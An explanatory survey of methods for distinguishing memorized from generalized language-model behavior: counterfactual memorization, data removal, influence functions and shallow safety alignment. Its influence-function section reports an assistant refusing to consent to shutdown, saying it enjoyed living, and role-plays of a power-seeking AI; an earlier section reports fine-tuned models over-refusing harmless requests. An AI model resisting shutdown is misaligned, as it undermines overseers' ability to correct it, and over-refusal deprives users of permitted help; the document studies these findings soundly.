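# Using perturbation stability to tell memorized from generalized behavior in language models

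## The question and the ideas it rests on

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. It chooses each token by computing how probable every possible next token is, given the text so far. Chatbots run on such models. Developers want certain behaviors, such as refusing dangerous requests, to hold wherever people use the model, so it matters why a model behaves as it does. When a chatbot declines to explain how to build a pipe bomb, it may be repeating a refusal that appeared almost word for word in its training data. Or training may have produced a more general disposition against helping people hurt others, which leads to the refusal. Perturbation stability is a proposed way to distinguish these cases by changing the training data or the model's internal numbers and measuring how much of the behavior remains.

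The refusal alone doesn't show which cause is at work, because either could produce it. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) show that two models can refuse the same harmful requests but respond very differently to harmless ones. They trained two copies of Llama-3.1-8B on the same 256 safety-related requests, paired with different answers. One copy trained on answers that opened with a stock apology and then gave reasons, and the other trained on the reasons alone. Both copies declined to help blow up a house. The first also declined to help blow up a balloon, while the second gave the steps. On AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, each copy complied about 2% of the time (on a second such set the rates were 2% and 6%). On XSTest-Safe, a set of harmless questions worded like harmful ones, the first copy answered 39% and the second 71%. An evaluator with only the AdvBench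 scores would have judged the two copies equally safe.

Neither copy was reciting, though. The first copy's refusals seem to have depended on wording such as "blow up", which is a kind of regularity, but the wrong one. Much of what models do falls somewhere between reciting stored text and applying a learned principle.

### How training produces a behavior

A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine how it turns a text into next-token probabilities. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, a score for how badly the model predicts. For a training text made of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$, the usual loss is

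$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A token that received probability 1/2 adds 0.69 to the loss; one that received 1/100 adds 4.6. After each batch of text, an algorithm shifts the weights slightly in a direction that lowers the total. The formula is indifferent to how the loss comes down. Storing the passage works, and so does acquiring the grammar, facts or arithmetic that make the passage predictable.

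Developers usually train a language model in stages. They first pretrain it on a very large amount of general text, then fine-tune the same weights on a much smaller, chosen set of examples, such as dialogues that show how the model should respond. For example, in *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of 1.7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of educational web text, then fine-tuned them on a collection of prompts and responses that included safety examples. Most alignment work, which tries to make a model behave as its developers intend, happens after pretraining, through fine-tuning on examples or rewards for preferred answers.

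### Memorization, generalization and the ground between them

Verbatim memorization means reproducing a training passage word for word, or nearly so. The common test gives the model the opening of a training passage and compares its continuation with the original. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) uses openings of 64 tokens and checks the next 48. Looser versions, surveyed in *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), accept a continuation that differs from the original by a few edits. Generalization here means that a behavior appears in situations unlike those the model trained on.

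A matching continuation is weaker evidence of storage than it looks. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, give the example of a training text that asks for 2<sup>100</sup> and supplies the 31-digit answer. A model that later produces those digits may have stored them, or it may have done the multiplication. Their remedy is to subtract whatever a good general-purpose model could have predicted anyway. With $p$ for the model under study and $p_{\text{ref}}$ for a reference model, their estimate of what they call unintended memorization of a text $x$ comes to

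$$\text{mem}(x) = \log_2 \max\{p(x),\, p_{\text{ref}}(x)\} - \log_2 p_{\text{ref}}(x),$$

measured in bits. Suppose the reference model gives a text one chance in 1,024 and the model under study gives it one in two. The studied model then holds nine bits about that text beyond general knowledge. For the digits of 2<sup>100</sup>, a reference model that can multiply brings the figure close to zero. The weak point is the choice of reference. For ordinary text, Morris and colleagues used a larger model whose training data included everything the studied model had trained on, and such a model could have stored some of the same passages itself. Anything both models had stored would then pass for general knowledge.

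An artificial language removes that difficulty. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, trained small models on six-token strings from a grammar with exactly two million possible sentences. A model that guesses uniformly over the 60-token vocabulary needs 35.44 bits to encode a string, while one that has learned the grammar but stored no particular sentence needs 20.93. If a model needs fewer than 20.93 bits for a training string, it must have stored specific strings. Early in training, the number of bits needed for training strings and for held-out strings fell together toward 20.93. Later, in the larger models, the number fell below 20.93 for training strings but rose again for held-out strings, so storage was growing and displacing the general pattern.

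Wang and colleagues conclude that the boundary between memorization and generalization is gradual. They contrast this with the account of Morris and colleagues, in which models store individual samples until their capacity runs out and only then learn reusable patterns. Both could be right about their own setting, since one set of experiments follows training over time and the other mainly varies the amount of data. In either account, the basis of a behavior can change during training, so a finding about one saved version of a model may not hold for the next.

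Much behavior is neither purely memorized nor purely generalized. Merullo and colleagues point to facts such as "Paris is the capital of France". A model has to get the fact from somewhere, yet it can use it in sentences that no training text contained. Arithmetic is mixed in another way, since the sum may be new while the rules and basic number facts may be remembered. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (2026) presents a theory of this mixture, in which one network must both learn a rule and store arbitrary facts.

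Memorization and generalization may even share circuits, the parts of a network that account for a given behavior. *Reason to Rote* (2025) compares circuits in models that had memorized wrong answers mixed into their training data. The circuits for generalization appeared to lie inside the circuits for memorization. If that holds more widely, damaging the circuits for generalization could also disrupt memorized answers, which would complicate any test that relies on damaging the network.

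### The hypothesis

The proposal under test is that removing a few training examples, or overwriting their effect on the weights, should break a behavior that depends on those examples. A behavior that depends on structure shared by many examples should survive, because the remaining examples still support it.

Perturbation stability measures this. Let $b$ be how often the behavior appears before a change and $b'$ how often it appears afterwards. The fraction of the behavior that survives is $b'/b$, which is meaningful only relative to the size of the change. A model that refused 98% of harmful requests and now refuses 49% has kept half of the behavior. That is low stability if the change was deleting ten training examples, but fairly high if it was deleting a million.

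Researchers use three kinds of perturbation. They can remove training examples and retrain the model, or use influence functions to estimate the effect of the removal without retraining. They can change the weights of a finished model directly, for example along directions chosen by loss curvature, which is how sharply the error rises when the weights move a small distance. Or they can train the model further on other material and see which behaviors fade, including refusals. The size of the first change is measured in examples, the second in distance in weight space, and the third in training steps, so scores from different methods can't be compared directly.

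In principle, stability could mislead in both directions. If a training set holds ten thousand copies of one dialogue, deleting a hundred of them will change very little, and the behavior will look well supported even though the model is only reciting. A general skill learned late in training, and only weakly, might vanish after a little more training. Morris and colleagues also object that definitions of memorization based on stability under changes to the training set depend on the learning algorithm and how it behaves, whereas an evaluator often has only one finished model. This objection applies most to data removal, since someone who has the weights can alter them or train them further without knowing how they were produced.

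Rewording the prompt is a different test, though people often describe it in similar terms. It changes only the input, not the data or the weights, so it tests how far a behavior extends to variations on a familiar case. The test rests on the perturbation sensitivity hypothesis, which holds that small changes in wording should make performance fall sharply on memorized items but only slowly where the model has real understanding. Results are mixed. Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Learned or Memorized?*, tested eight code-writing models and found unusually low sensitivity on two benchmarks that researchers had long suspected of leaking into training data. This could mean real generalization, but they concede that it could also mean the items were duplicated so much that the models tolerate noise around each memorized one. Zhang and Emami (2026), in *Memory Dial*, trained otherwise identical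 models under increasing pressure to memorize and found no clear effect on robustness to perturbed inputs, though accuracy on that four-choice test stayed near 30% throughout and had little room to fall.

### Durability and breadth

Durability and breadth are easy to confuse. Stability tests measure durability, which is whether a behavior survives later disturbance. Breadth is whether the behavior appears in situations unlike the training. Human memory offers familiar examples with both properties, only one, or neither.

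| | Narrow | Broad |
|---|---|---|
| **Durable** | A childhood phone number, still there after forty years and no help with any other number | Swimming, which works in any pool or lake, even after years out of the water |
| **Fragile** | A hotel room number, gone the day after checkout | Italian from an evening class, good enough for new sentences and gone after two years without practice |

The hypothesis supposes that most behaviors of language models are either durable and broad, like swimming, or fragile and narrow, like remembering a hotel room number. If so, an evaluator can measure durability and infer breadth. The inference would fail for behaviors that are durable but narrow, like remembering a phone number, or broad but fragile, like evening-class Italian. The phone number has an obvious counterpart in language models. Xiong and colleagues report that duplication in the training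 data strongly increases verbatim reproduction, so a model might durably retain a passage that appears thousands of times without the passage serving any wider purpose.

The distinction matters in practice for safety. A developer who learns that a model's refusals survive a month of further training has learned something useful about their durability. It is usually more pressing to know their breadth, meaning whether the model would also refuse kinds of harmful requests that nobody thought to include in training.

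### What "shallow alignment" means

Writers on AI safety use the phrase "shallow alignment" for several different things. One sense concerns which part of a response safety training changes. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a finding by Qi and colleagues that safety training can produce apparent refusals by changing mainly the probabilities of the first few tokens. Such a model may start with an apology instead of "Sure", and much of its safety depends on those first tokens.

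A second sense is that the training is easy to undo because it left the underlying abilities in place. Li and colleagues use "shallow and fragile" to describe safety training that changes behavior without substantially altering capabilities. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) considers the related hypothesis that some later training changes visible responses more readily than it changes broader knowledge and reasoning. It finds the evidence from selected models compatible with this hypothesis, but warns against concluding that such training affects only style.

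The third sense concerns how far trained behavior extends beyond the training examples. *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* (2025) accepts the second sense but gives more importance to this one. It argues that training on human preferences corrects behavior for prompts like those in the training set. Practice at refusing a request about bombs typically carries over to one about missiles but fails against an unfamiliar kind of manipulation. This sense also covers reliance on surface features. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) took harmful training requests, removed the harmful part, and tested a fine-tuned model on the harmless remainder. The model refused 71% of these, against under 4% before the fine-tuning. When the researchers reworded the remainders in three steps, each further from the original, refusals went from 71% to 64% to 45%. The requests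 were harmless at every step, so refusals fell because the requests resembled the training examples less.

"Shallow alignment" here has the third sense, meaning good behavior that stops at the trained cases or depends on their surface forms. Deep alignment is good behavior that comes from a disposition that also governs unfamiliar cases. The second sense would be a bad choice here because it makes fragility part of the definition. Durable alignment would then count as deep by definition, so we could not investigate whether it is.

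## Removing one training example and retraining

The most literal stability test removes one training example, trains the model again and checks whether the behavior is still there. Suppose a model can predict most of the words in a newspaper report about a flood in a small town. If a second model, trained on everything except that report, does much worse on it, then the first model's success depended on the report. If the second model does equally well, the ability came from somewhere else. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, turned this comparison into a score for every document in a training set:

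$$\text{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{S \ni x}\big[M(A(S), x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{S \not\ni x}\big[M(A(S), x)\big].$$

Here $S$ is a random part of the training data, $A(S)$ is the model trained on it, and $M$ is the model's accuracy on document $x$. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many choices of $S$ and many training runs. To measure accuracy, the researchers gave the model the true text up to each point and counted how often its most probable next token was correct. If models trained on a document get 70% of its tokens right and models not trained on it get 40%, the document's counterfactual memorization is 0.30.

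### The estimator

Training two models that differ in a single document would not give a usable answer because, as Zhang and colleagues note, the randomness of training swamps the effect of one document. Averaging over many pairs would help, but every document would need its own pairs. Feldman and Zhang (2020) calculated in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* that, for an image classifier with 50,000 training images, getting every score to within about 0.1 would take millions of training runs.

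Their solution was to reuse the same models for every example. Zhang and colleagues applied it to text as follows:

1. They took the first $2^{21}$ documents (about 2.1 million) from each of three collections, which held news stories, general web pages and Wikipedia articles.
2. For each collection they drew 400 random subsets, each with 25% of the documents, and trained a model of about 112 million weights on each subset.
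3. For any one document, about 100 of the 400 models had trained on it and about 300 had not. They measured the accuracy of all 400 on that document.
4. They subtracted the average of the 300 from the average of the 100.

The same 400 models serve for all two million documents, because each document splits them into a different 100 and 300. The two groups also differ in which other documents they saw, but those differences are random and mostly average out. Feldman and Zhang proved a bound on the error that remains. With $t$ models, and with $p$ for the smaller of the shares of data that each subset includes and leaves out, the expected squared error is at most

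$$\frac{1}{pt} + \frac{1}{(1-p)t} + \frac{e^{-pt/16}}{2}.$$

In their largest experiment, which trained 2,000 models on 70% of the images each, the typical error was at most 0.05. Zhang and colleagues checked their estimates by splitting their 400 models into separate groups and comparing how each group ranked the documents. The rankings disagreed when the groups were small but agreed closely when each group had about 96 models or more.

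### What scores high and low

The highest scores went to text with an unusual form. Among the news stories, an old press notice in capital letters scored 0.65, and a recipe and a notice partly in Arabic each scored 0.58. Reports of particular events came next, such as a story about a suspended Texas student at 0.28. Posts from a stock-options site, which reused one paragraph and changed only the company and the prices, were near the bottom at 0.04. Some garbled or foreign-language text scored low for a different reason. Models predicted it badly even after training on it, so a low score doesn't show that a model has learned anything general.

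Scores also rose with the number of epochs, or passes through the training data. On the news collection, the scores of 59% of documents increased at every stage the researchers measured, and no document's score fell appreciably. The researchers trained for 60 epochs, although accuracy on new text began to fall after about five. Some of the increase could therefore have come from the 300 models getting worse at a document they had never seen, rather than from the 100 that had seen it getting better. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) avoids this problem by comparing a model trained on a text with the best result, at any epoch, of a model trained without it. This stricter score, contextual memorization, is never higher than the counterfactual one.

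### The link to test error

Learning theorists study a closely related quantity called algorithmic stability, which is how much the result of training changes when one training example changes. On average, it equals the gap between how well a model does on its training data and on new data.

To see why, take a training set $S$ of $n$ examples $z_1, \dots, z_n$, all random draws from one source. Draw a fresh example $z_i'$ from the same source and put it in place of $z_i$, which gives a slightly different training set $S^{(i)}$. Write $\ell(A_S, z)$ for the loss on example $z$ of a model trained on $S$. Then

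$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(A_S) - \hat{R}_S(A_S)\big] = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(A_S, z_i') - \ell(A_{S^{(i)}}, z_i')\big],$$

where $R$ is the average loss on new examples from the source and $\hat{R}_S$ is the average loss on the training set. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) gives a short proof. Both losses on the right are losses on $z_i'$. The model $A_S$ never trained on $z_i'$, so its expected loss there is ordinary test loss. The model $A_{S^{(i)}}$ did train on $z_i'$, and since $z_i$ and $z_i'$ come from the same source, its expected loss there is the same as ordinary training loss. The difference is the gap.

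*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) gives a version for deleting an example instead of replacing it. Average memorization equals average training accuracy minus average test accuracy, apart from a difference that is usually smaller than $1/n$. The news models of Zhang and colleagues fit this well. They correctly predicted 47.6% of tokens in documents they had trained on and 31.1% in new ones, so the average score should be about 0.165. 85% of documents never scored above 0.2, and only 0.5% never scored above 0.1.

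The equation can't classify a single behavior, though. An average of 0.165 could mean that every document scores 0.165, or that about a sixth of them score 1 and the rest score 0. The equation also averages over randomly drawn training sets, while a developer has only one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that average stability alone gives no high-probability guarantee about a particular training set, and that such guarantees usually require a limit on the worst case.

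The theorem also covers only new examples from the same source as the training data, so it doesn't show how broadly a behavior generalizes. A model could refuse new harmful requests of the kinds in its safety training as often as it refuses the training requests themselves, and still comply with a kind of harmful request that the source never produces.

### Why good generalization can require memorization

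Feldman argues that a learner may have to depend on single examples to do well on new cases, whereas under the stability hypothesis such dependence is a sign of narrow learning.

Photographs of birds vary in species, angle and background. A few kinds are common and a great many are rare, a pattern known as a long tail. When a program learns to label photographs from a training set of $n$, some kinds will appear exactly once. If nothing else in the data reveals the right label for such a photograph, the program must memorize the label or get it wrong. Memorizing is useful if that kind makes up about one in $n$ of all photographs, because more will probably turn up later, but useless if the photograph is an outlier that will never recur. The program can't distinguish these cases from a single example, so it must memorize the outliers too in order to avoid missing the useful cases.

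Feldman put a price on failing to do this. Let $\tau_1$ be the share of future cases that belong, on average, to a kind that appeared exactly once in training. Then

$$\text{error} \ge \text{best possible error} + \tau_1 \times (\text{number of one-off examples the learner gets wrong}).$$

His example has 50,000 kinds, 50,000 training examples, and frequencies that follow Zipf's law, under which the tenth most common kind is a tenth as frequent as the most common. About 17% of the training examples are the only ones of their kind, and $\tau_1$ is about $0.47/n$. A learner that guesses among ten labels on those examples gets nine in ten of them wrong, which adds about $0.17 \times 0.47 \times 0.9$, or 7 percentage points, to a best possible error of about 15%.

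The result depends on the data having many kinds of example with frequencies near $1/n$. If the data has none, Feldman shows that ignoring one-off examples barely increases error on new data. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, says it is unclear how far the theory extends to more typical datasets.

The experiments so far mostly support the theory. Feldman and Zhang found that about 32% of the images in ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, had memorization scores of at least 0.3. Removing all of these from training lowered test accuracy by 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number of random images lowered it by 2.6. The difference is modest, but if memorized examples were useless, removing them should have lowered accuracy less than removing random ones. Feldman and Zhang also found 1,641 pairs in which a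 memorized training image clearly improved accuracy on a particular test image, and in most pairs the two images were visibly alike. The pairs involved 1,462 test images, of which 1,298 depended strongly on just one training image. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) was the first to test the theory on language tasks, and the survey counts its results as more support. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) goes further and argues that a model can combine memorized rare items to handle new cases.

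A behavior can therefore depend on one training example and still be useful on new inputs. In the ImageNet pairs, the training example helped with similar-looking pictures, while in the language models of Zhang and colleagues it usually helped only with near-copies. For example, training on one website's version of a news agency report about Pope Benedict XVI raised accuracy on another site's version by 0.12. The researchers suspect that more capable models would show such effects between documents that share meaning but no wording, but they could not test this with their small models.

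### Why repeated text looks like a rule

Repetition causes a worse error, since removing one copy of a stored passage leaves the others, and the passage looks stable.

A small calculation shows how quickly this happens. Suppose a model gets 90% of a passage's tokens right if it trained on at least one copy and 30% if it saw none, and that further copies make no difference. Each model trains on a random 25% of the data, as in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues. Now score one particular copy out of $k$. Models that trained on it always reach 0.9. A model that didn't train on it falls to 0.3 only if its subset also missed the other $k-1$ copies, which has probability $0.75^{k-1}$. The score is therefore

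$$\text{mem} = (0.9 - 0.3) \times 0.75^{\,k-1}.$$

| Source of the behavior | Accuracy with this copy | Accuracy without this copy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rote, 1 copy | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Rote, 5 copies | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.19 |
| Rote, 20 copies | 0.90 | 0.897 | 0.003 |
| Learned rule | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |

No practical experiment could separate the last two rows. When Zhang and colleagues used the same method to measure one document's effect on another, they saw no noticeable relationship between documents with scores below 0.02. A passage a model memorized from twenty copies therefore gets the same result as a rule that needs no particular example.

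Real data show the same tendency. Among the about 38,000 news documents with at least one near-duplicate in the collection, the correlation between a document's score and its number of near-duplicates was −0.39, so more repetition went with lower scores. Verbatim reproduction, by contrast, increases with repetition. Zhang and colleagues intended their score to fall as repetition rises, since they wanted to filter out stock phrases and common knowledge and find rare, possibly private, information. The score suits that purpose, but a low score is poor evidence that a model has learned a general rule, because text it memorized through repetition can also score low.

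Safety training is especially prone to this problem because its examples often resemble one another. Deleting any one of the 256 apologetic refusals in Kim and Kim's experiment would probably have changed nothing, even though the resulting behavior seems to have depended on surface wording.

In *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025) created near-duplicates to measure their effect. They fine-tuned a model with 1.3 billion weights 1,000 times, each time on a random half of the data. The data contained 1,000 unique question-and-answer records and five versions of each of 100 other records, four of them with one token of the answer changed at random. Adding a record to the training set lowered the loss on that record by an average of 1.41 if it was unique and 0.50 if it had near-duplicates. Yet the models reproduced the answers far more closely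 for records with near-duplicates, scoring 0.36 on a standard measure of text overlap, compared with 0.07 for unique records.

The score fell from 1.41 to 0.50, about a third of its original value. The calculation above predicts a fall to a sixteenth when each subset holds half the data and the five copies are interchangeable. The drop was probably smaller because each altered version had its own odd token, so the copies weren't interchangeable, and because extra copies kept lowering the loss. Rote text in real training sets may therefore need more repetition than the table suggests before the score stops detecting it.

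### Attempts at repair

Meeus and colleagues propose looking at the effect of every training example on the behavior, not just the effect of the example in question. For unique records, the most influential example had on average 9.1 times the effect of the second most influential. For records with near-duplicates, the ratio was 1.3 because the effect was spread across the five versions. This works well for five copies, but with hundreds, the effect of each copy would shrink toward zero, and the pattern would again look like that of a rule supported by many examples.

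Another option is to remove all the copies together, as Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026) did in a controlled experiment in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*. Their training sets mixed exact copies of a sentence with loose variants that shared 20% of its tokens, ranging from no copies and 180 variants to 60 copies and no variants. For the comparison models, they deleted every exact copy but kept the variants. Counterfactual memorization rose as copies replaced variants, as a measure of rote learning should. In a real training set, however, someone must first decide which texts count as copies, and a broad enough definition would mean removing a whole class of data.

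Training a frontier model 400 times would also be too expensive. Influence functions avoid the retraining. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) instead compares the model under study with a single reference model. It counts a code function from the training data as memorized if the model under study reproduces it almost word for word and the reference model doesn't. About 0.5% of functions met this test.

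The main proposal of Tiwari and colleagues needs no second model at all. Split a training passage into an opening $p$ and a continuation $s$. Their criterion counts the passage as memorized if

$$P(s \mid p) > m \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{P(s \mid p)}{P(s)} > n,$$

where $m$ and $n$ are thresholds and $P(s)$ is the average probability of the same continuation after openings picked at random from the training data. A model may complete "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe" simply because that name is common everywhere. The ratio is then low, and the passage doesn't count as memorized. In a check on 50 passages, for which the researchers also retrained models without each passage, the ratio had a correlation of 0.71 with counterfactual memorization. They then applied the criterion to the largest models in two openly available families, Llama and OPT. Between 55% and 90% of the passages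 that a simple reproduction test would call memorized failed it.

This fixes the worst case in the table. A passage that appears twenty times with the same opening still has a continuation that is likely after that opening and unlikely elsewhere, so it counts as memorized. But the criterion can be wrong in both directions, because a common continuation isn't necessarily a learned rule. A model that works out 2<sup>100</sup> by multiplying gives the digits a high probability after the question and almost none after a random opening, so the criterion would call its answer memorized. If most prompts in a safety dataset used for later training lead to the same stock apology, the criterion would wrongly call the apology general because it is common. Tiwari and colleagues tested only models without such later training, and say that their way of estimating $P(s)$ would need adapting for the others.

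In *HUBBLE*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) instead set the number of repetitions before training. They trained pairs of models with 1 billion or 8 billion weights on 100 or 500 billion tokens of web text. One model in each pair was trained only on this ordinary text. The other's training data also included book passages, invented biographies and test questions, each inserted 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times after the researchers removed matching documents from the original data. Because they assigned these counts at random, comparing texts inserted 16 times with texts never inserted gives the average effect of 16 repetitions within a single model. The comparison doesn't give the effect for any one text, and it can't be applied to a model someone else has already built because it requires control over pretraining.

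The same number of copies of a text had less effect in the models trained on 500 billion tokens than in those trained on 100 billion. The final model did not retain texts that the researchers inserted only in the first quarter of training.

Hubble also tests breadth directly. Some of the inserted test questions came from WinoGrande, a set of sentence puzzles that can be written as fill-in-the-blank or multiple-choice questions. When tested in one format, the models did worse on puzzles they had seen in the other format than on puzzles they had never seen. For puzzles inserted as multiple-choice questions, accuracy on the fill-in version fell as the number of copies rose. Removing one of 256 copies would barely change what such a model had learned, even though that learning didn't carry over to the other format.

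When Wei and colleagues inserted many paraphrases of a biography instead of exact copies, the 8-billion-weight model got better at supplying personal details from a name alone, at least at high repetition counts. Paraphrasing didn't work for questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. A model trained on paraphrases of a question still couldn't answer the original.

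## Estimating the effect of removal with influence functions

An influence function uses only one trained model to estimate the effect of removing a training example. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang brought it to deep learning in 2017. The method estimates how the trained weights would shift if one example counted slightly more or less in training, and how that shift would change a chosen output.

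### The formula

Suppose training has found the weights $\theta^*$ that minimize the average loss over $N$ examples. Now give one example $z$ a little extra weight $\epsilon$:

$$\theta^*(\epsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(z_i, \theta) + \epsilon\, L(z, \theta)\right].$$

At a minimum, the gradient of the bracketed expression is zero. (A gradient lists how fast a quantity changes as each weight moves.) Differentiating that condition with respect to $\epsilon$, at $\epsilon = 0$, gives

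$$H\,\frac{d\theta^*}{d\epsilon} + \nabla L(z, \theta^*) = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d\theta^*}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1}\nabla L(z, \theta^*).$$

$H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how the average loss curves in every direction. Let $f$ be the output of interest, such as the log-probability of a particular answer. By the chain rule, the influence of $z$ on $f$ is

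$$I_f(z) = -\nabla f(\theta^*)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z, \theta^*).$$

Deleting the example corresponds to $\epsilon = -1/N$, so the predicted change in the output is $-I_f(z)/N$.

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The example's gradient, with the minus sign, is the direction in which training on that example pushes the weights. The inverse Hessian determines how far the weights move in response. They move far in directions where the loss is nearly flat and barely move in directions where it curves sharply, because there the rest of the training data holds them in place. The output gradient then gives the effect of that movement on the output.

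With a single weight, a push of size 1 moves the weight by 0.1 if the curvature is 10, and by 10 if the curvature is 0.1. This fits the stability hypothesis, since an example has little influence when many others already constrain the same direction.

### What the calculation estimates in a large network

The derivation assumes that one set of weights is best and that training has reached it. Neither assumption holds for large networks. Many settings of the weights fit the data equally well, so the loss is flat in some directions and $H$ has no inverse. Developers also stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, so the curvature can be negative.

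Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, therefore adopt a reinterpretation that Bae and others had proposed in 2022. It starts from the finished weights $\theta^s$, whether or not training has converged, and defines a new problem:

$$\theta(\epsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D_i(\theta, \theta^s) + \epsilon\, L(z, \theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta - \theta^s\rVert^2\right].$$

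Here $D_i$ measures how far the model's output on training example $i$ has moved from the finished model's output. The last term penalizes movement of the weights, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of that penalty. The solution, called the proximal Bregman response function, is how the finished model would change if someone nudged it toward one example while keeping its weights and its other outputs close to where they were. The influence formula becomes

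$$I_f(z) \approx -\nabla f(\theta^s)^{\top} (G + \lambda I)^{-1}\, \nabla L(z, \theta^s),$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $G$, the Gauss-Newton Hessian, is an approximation to $H$ that never has negative curvature. Adding $\lambda$ makes the curvature positive in every direction, so the inverse always exists.

A small adjustment to a trained model is much more limited than removing an example before training. A model trained without the example might have developed different internal circuits, and Grosse and colleagues expect influence functions to miss such changes.

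### Making it affordable

For 52 billion weights, $G$ would have about $2.7 \times 10^{21}$ entries. K-FAC approximates $G$ one layer at a time, using pairs of much smaller matrices. The eigenvalue-corrected version, EK-FAC, keeps the directions that K-FAC finds but measures the curvature along each one separately. Researchers fit EK-FAC once per model, after which each query needs only some matrix multiplications. The standard earlier method, LiSSA, often takes thousands of steps per query.

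On small networks and on a language model with 810 million weights, EK-FAC matched the proximal Bregman response about as well as LiSSA did. Grosse and colleagues did not compare EK-FAC's estimates with actual retraining, which would have taken too much compute.

They applied the method to four language models, the largest with 52 billion weights. The largest model in earlier work was a vision model with 300 million. Most of the remaining computation was calculating a gradient for every candidate training text, which for the whole training set would have taken as much compute as pretraining. They compressed the gradients of many queries to fit them all in memory, then computed each training gradient once and used it for every query. Most of their searches covered at least 10 million sequences of 512 tokens, a fraction of the pretraining data. They also limited the calculation to one type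 of layer, which holds most of the weights.

### Which training texts matter

A reported score of 1 means that adding one copy of a sequence to the training data would raise the log-probability of the whole completion by 1, making it about 2.7 times as likely.

Influence was heavy-tailed, with a few sequences scoring far above the rest. In the model with 22 billion weights, the top 1% of sequences accounted for between 12% and 52% of all positive influence, depending on the query. Even so, the researchers concluded that many examples had contributed to a response together, rather than just a handful. Scores above 0.1 were rare in the largest model, and none exceeded 1 for the eight queries they plotted. Producing a response takes far more information than a score of 1 represents.

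They also checked that the method could detect copying. For each of six famous passages that the assistant could complete, the 100 most influential sequences all contained nearly the same text as the passage. Apart from such quotations, they found no clear case of a response that copied a whole sentence or followed the ideas of a training paragraph.

In larger models, the influential training texts were related to the query more abstractly. For a school arithmetic problem about a girl selling clips, the influential texts included a legal document about elevator cable clips in the smallest model and worked solutions to other mathematics problems in the largest. The researchers also translated two English queries into Korean and Turkish. The English texts that had most influenced the originals had almost no influence on the translations in the smallest model, but more in larger models. This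 is evidence about breadth because it suggests that training on a text in one language would change behavior in another.

Influence functions can test breadth more directly, because they can score texts that were never in the training data. The researchers made up a fact, that the first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff. Sentences that gave the office before the name had high influence on the completion "Zorald Pfaff", even when reworded. Sentences that gave the name first had much less influence, and removing the office from them made no difference, so the influence they did have came from the name alone. A full training run might still generalize across word order in ways that a local estimate misses.

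The role-playing results matter most for alignment. When asked to consent to being shut down, an early assistant refused and said it enjoyed living and learning. In the largest model, the training passages that most influenced this response included a science-fiction scene in which a ship's computer seems lonely as its crew prepares to leave, and a story about a man close to death in a desert. Articles about the dangers of AI were the main influence on role-plays of a power-seeking AI. Grosse and colleagues found no near-identical sentences and concluded that the assistant was imitating at an abstract level, which they count as weak evidence against sophisticated planning.

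However, they calculated influence on pretrained models, while the responses came from an assistant that had also been fine-tuned. The results are therefore evidence about how the model became able to produce such a response, but can't explain why the assistant gave it instead of another.

### Two memorized passages with very different scores

If memorized outputs have concentrated influence, their top scores should be high. The largest model's scores don't follow that rule.

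| Completion | How the model probably produced it | Top influence |
|---|---|---|
| Three sentences of the Gettysburg Address | Recited | 0.452 |
| An argument against trading harmlessness for helpfulness | Composed | 0.126 |
| A role-played wish for power and resources | Composed | 0.088 |
| "the Consumer Price Index", as a measure of inflation | Recalled as a common fact | 0.055 |
| The second half of Tolstoy's line about happy families | Recited | 0.009 |

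The model had memorized both the Gettysburg Address and the Tolstoy line, yet their top scores differ by a factor of 50. By top score alone, the Tolstoy line would look less memorized than an argument about AI design for which the researchers found no source the model could have copied.

Length explains part of the gap. The scores apply to whole completions, and the Gettysburg completion has 47 words, while the Tolstoy completion has nine. Per word, the scores are about 0.0096 and 0.0010, still roughly a tenfold difference.

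Work by Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, suggests a reason for the rest. If the model gives the correct token probability $p$, the gradient of the usual loss satisfies

$$\nabla\big[-\log p\big] = (1-p)\,\nabla\!\left[-\log\frac{p}{1-p}\right].$$

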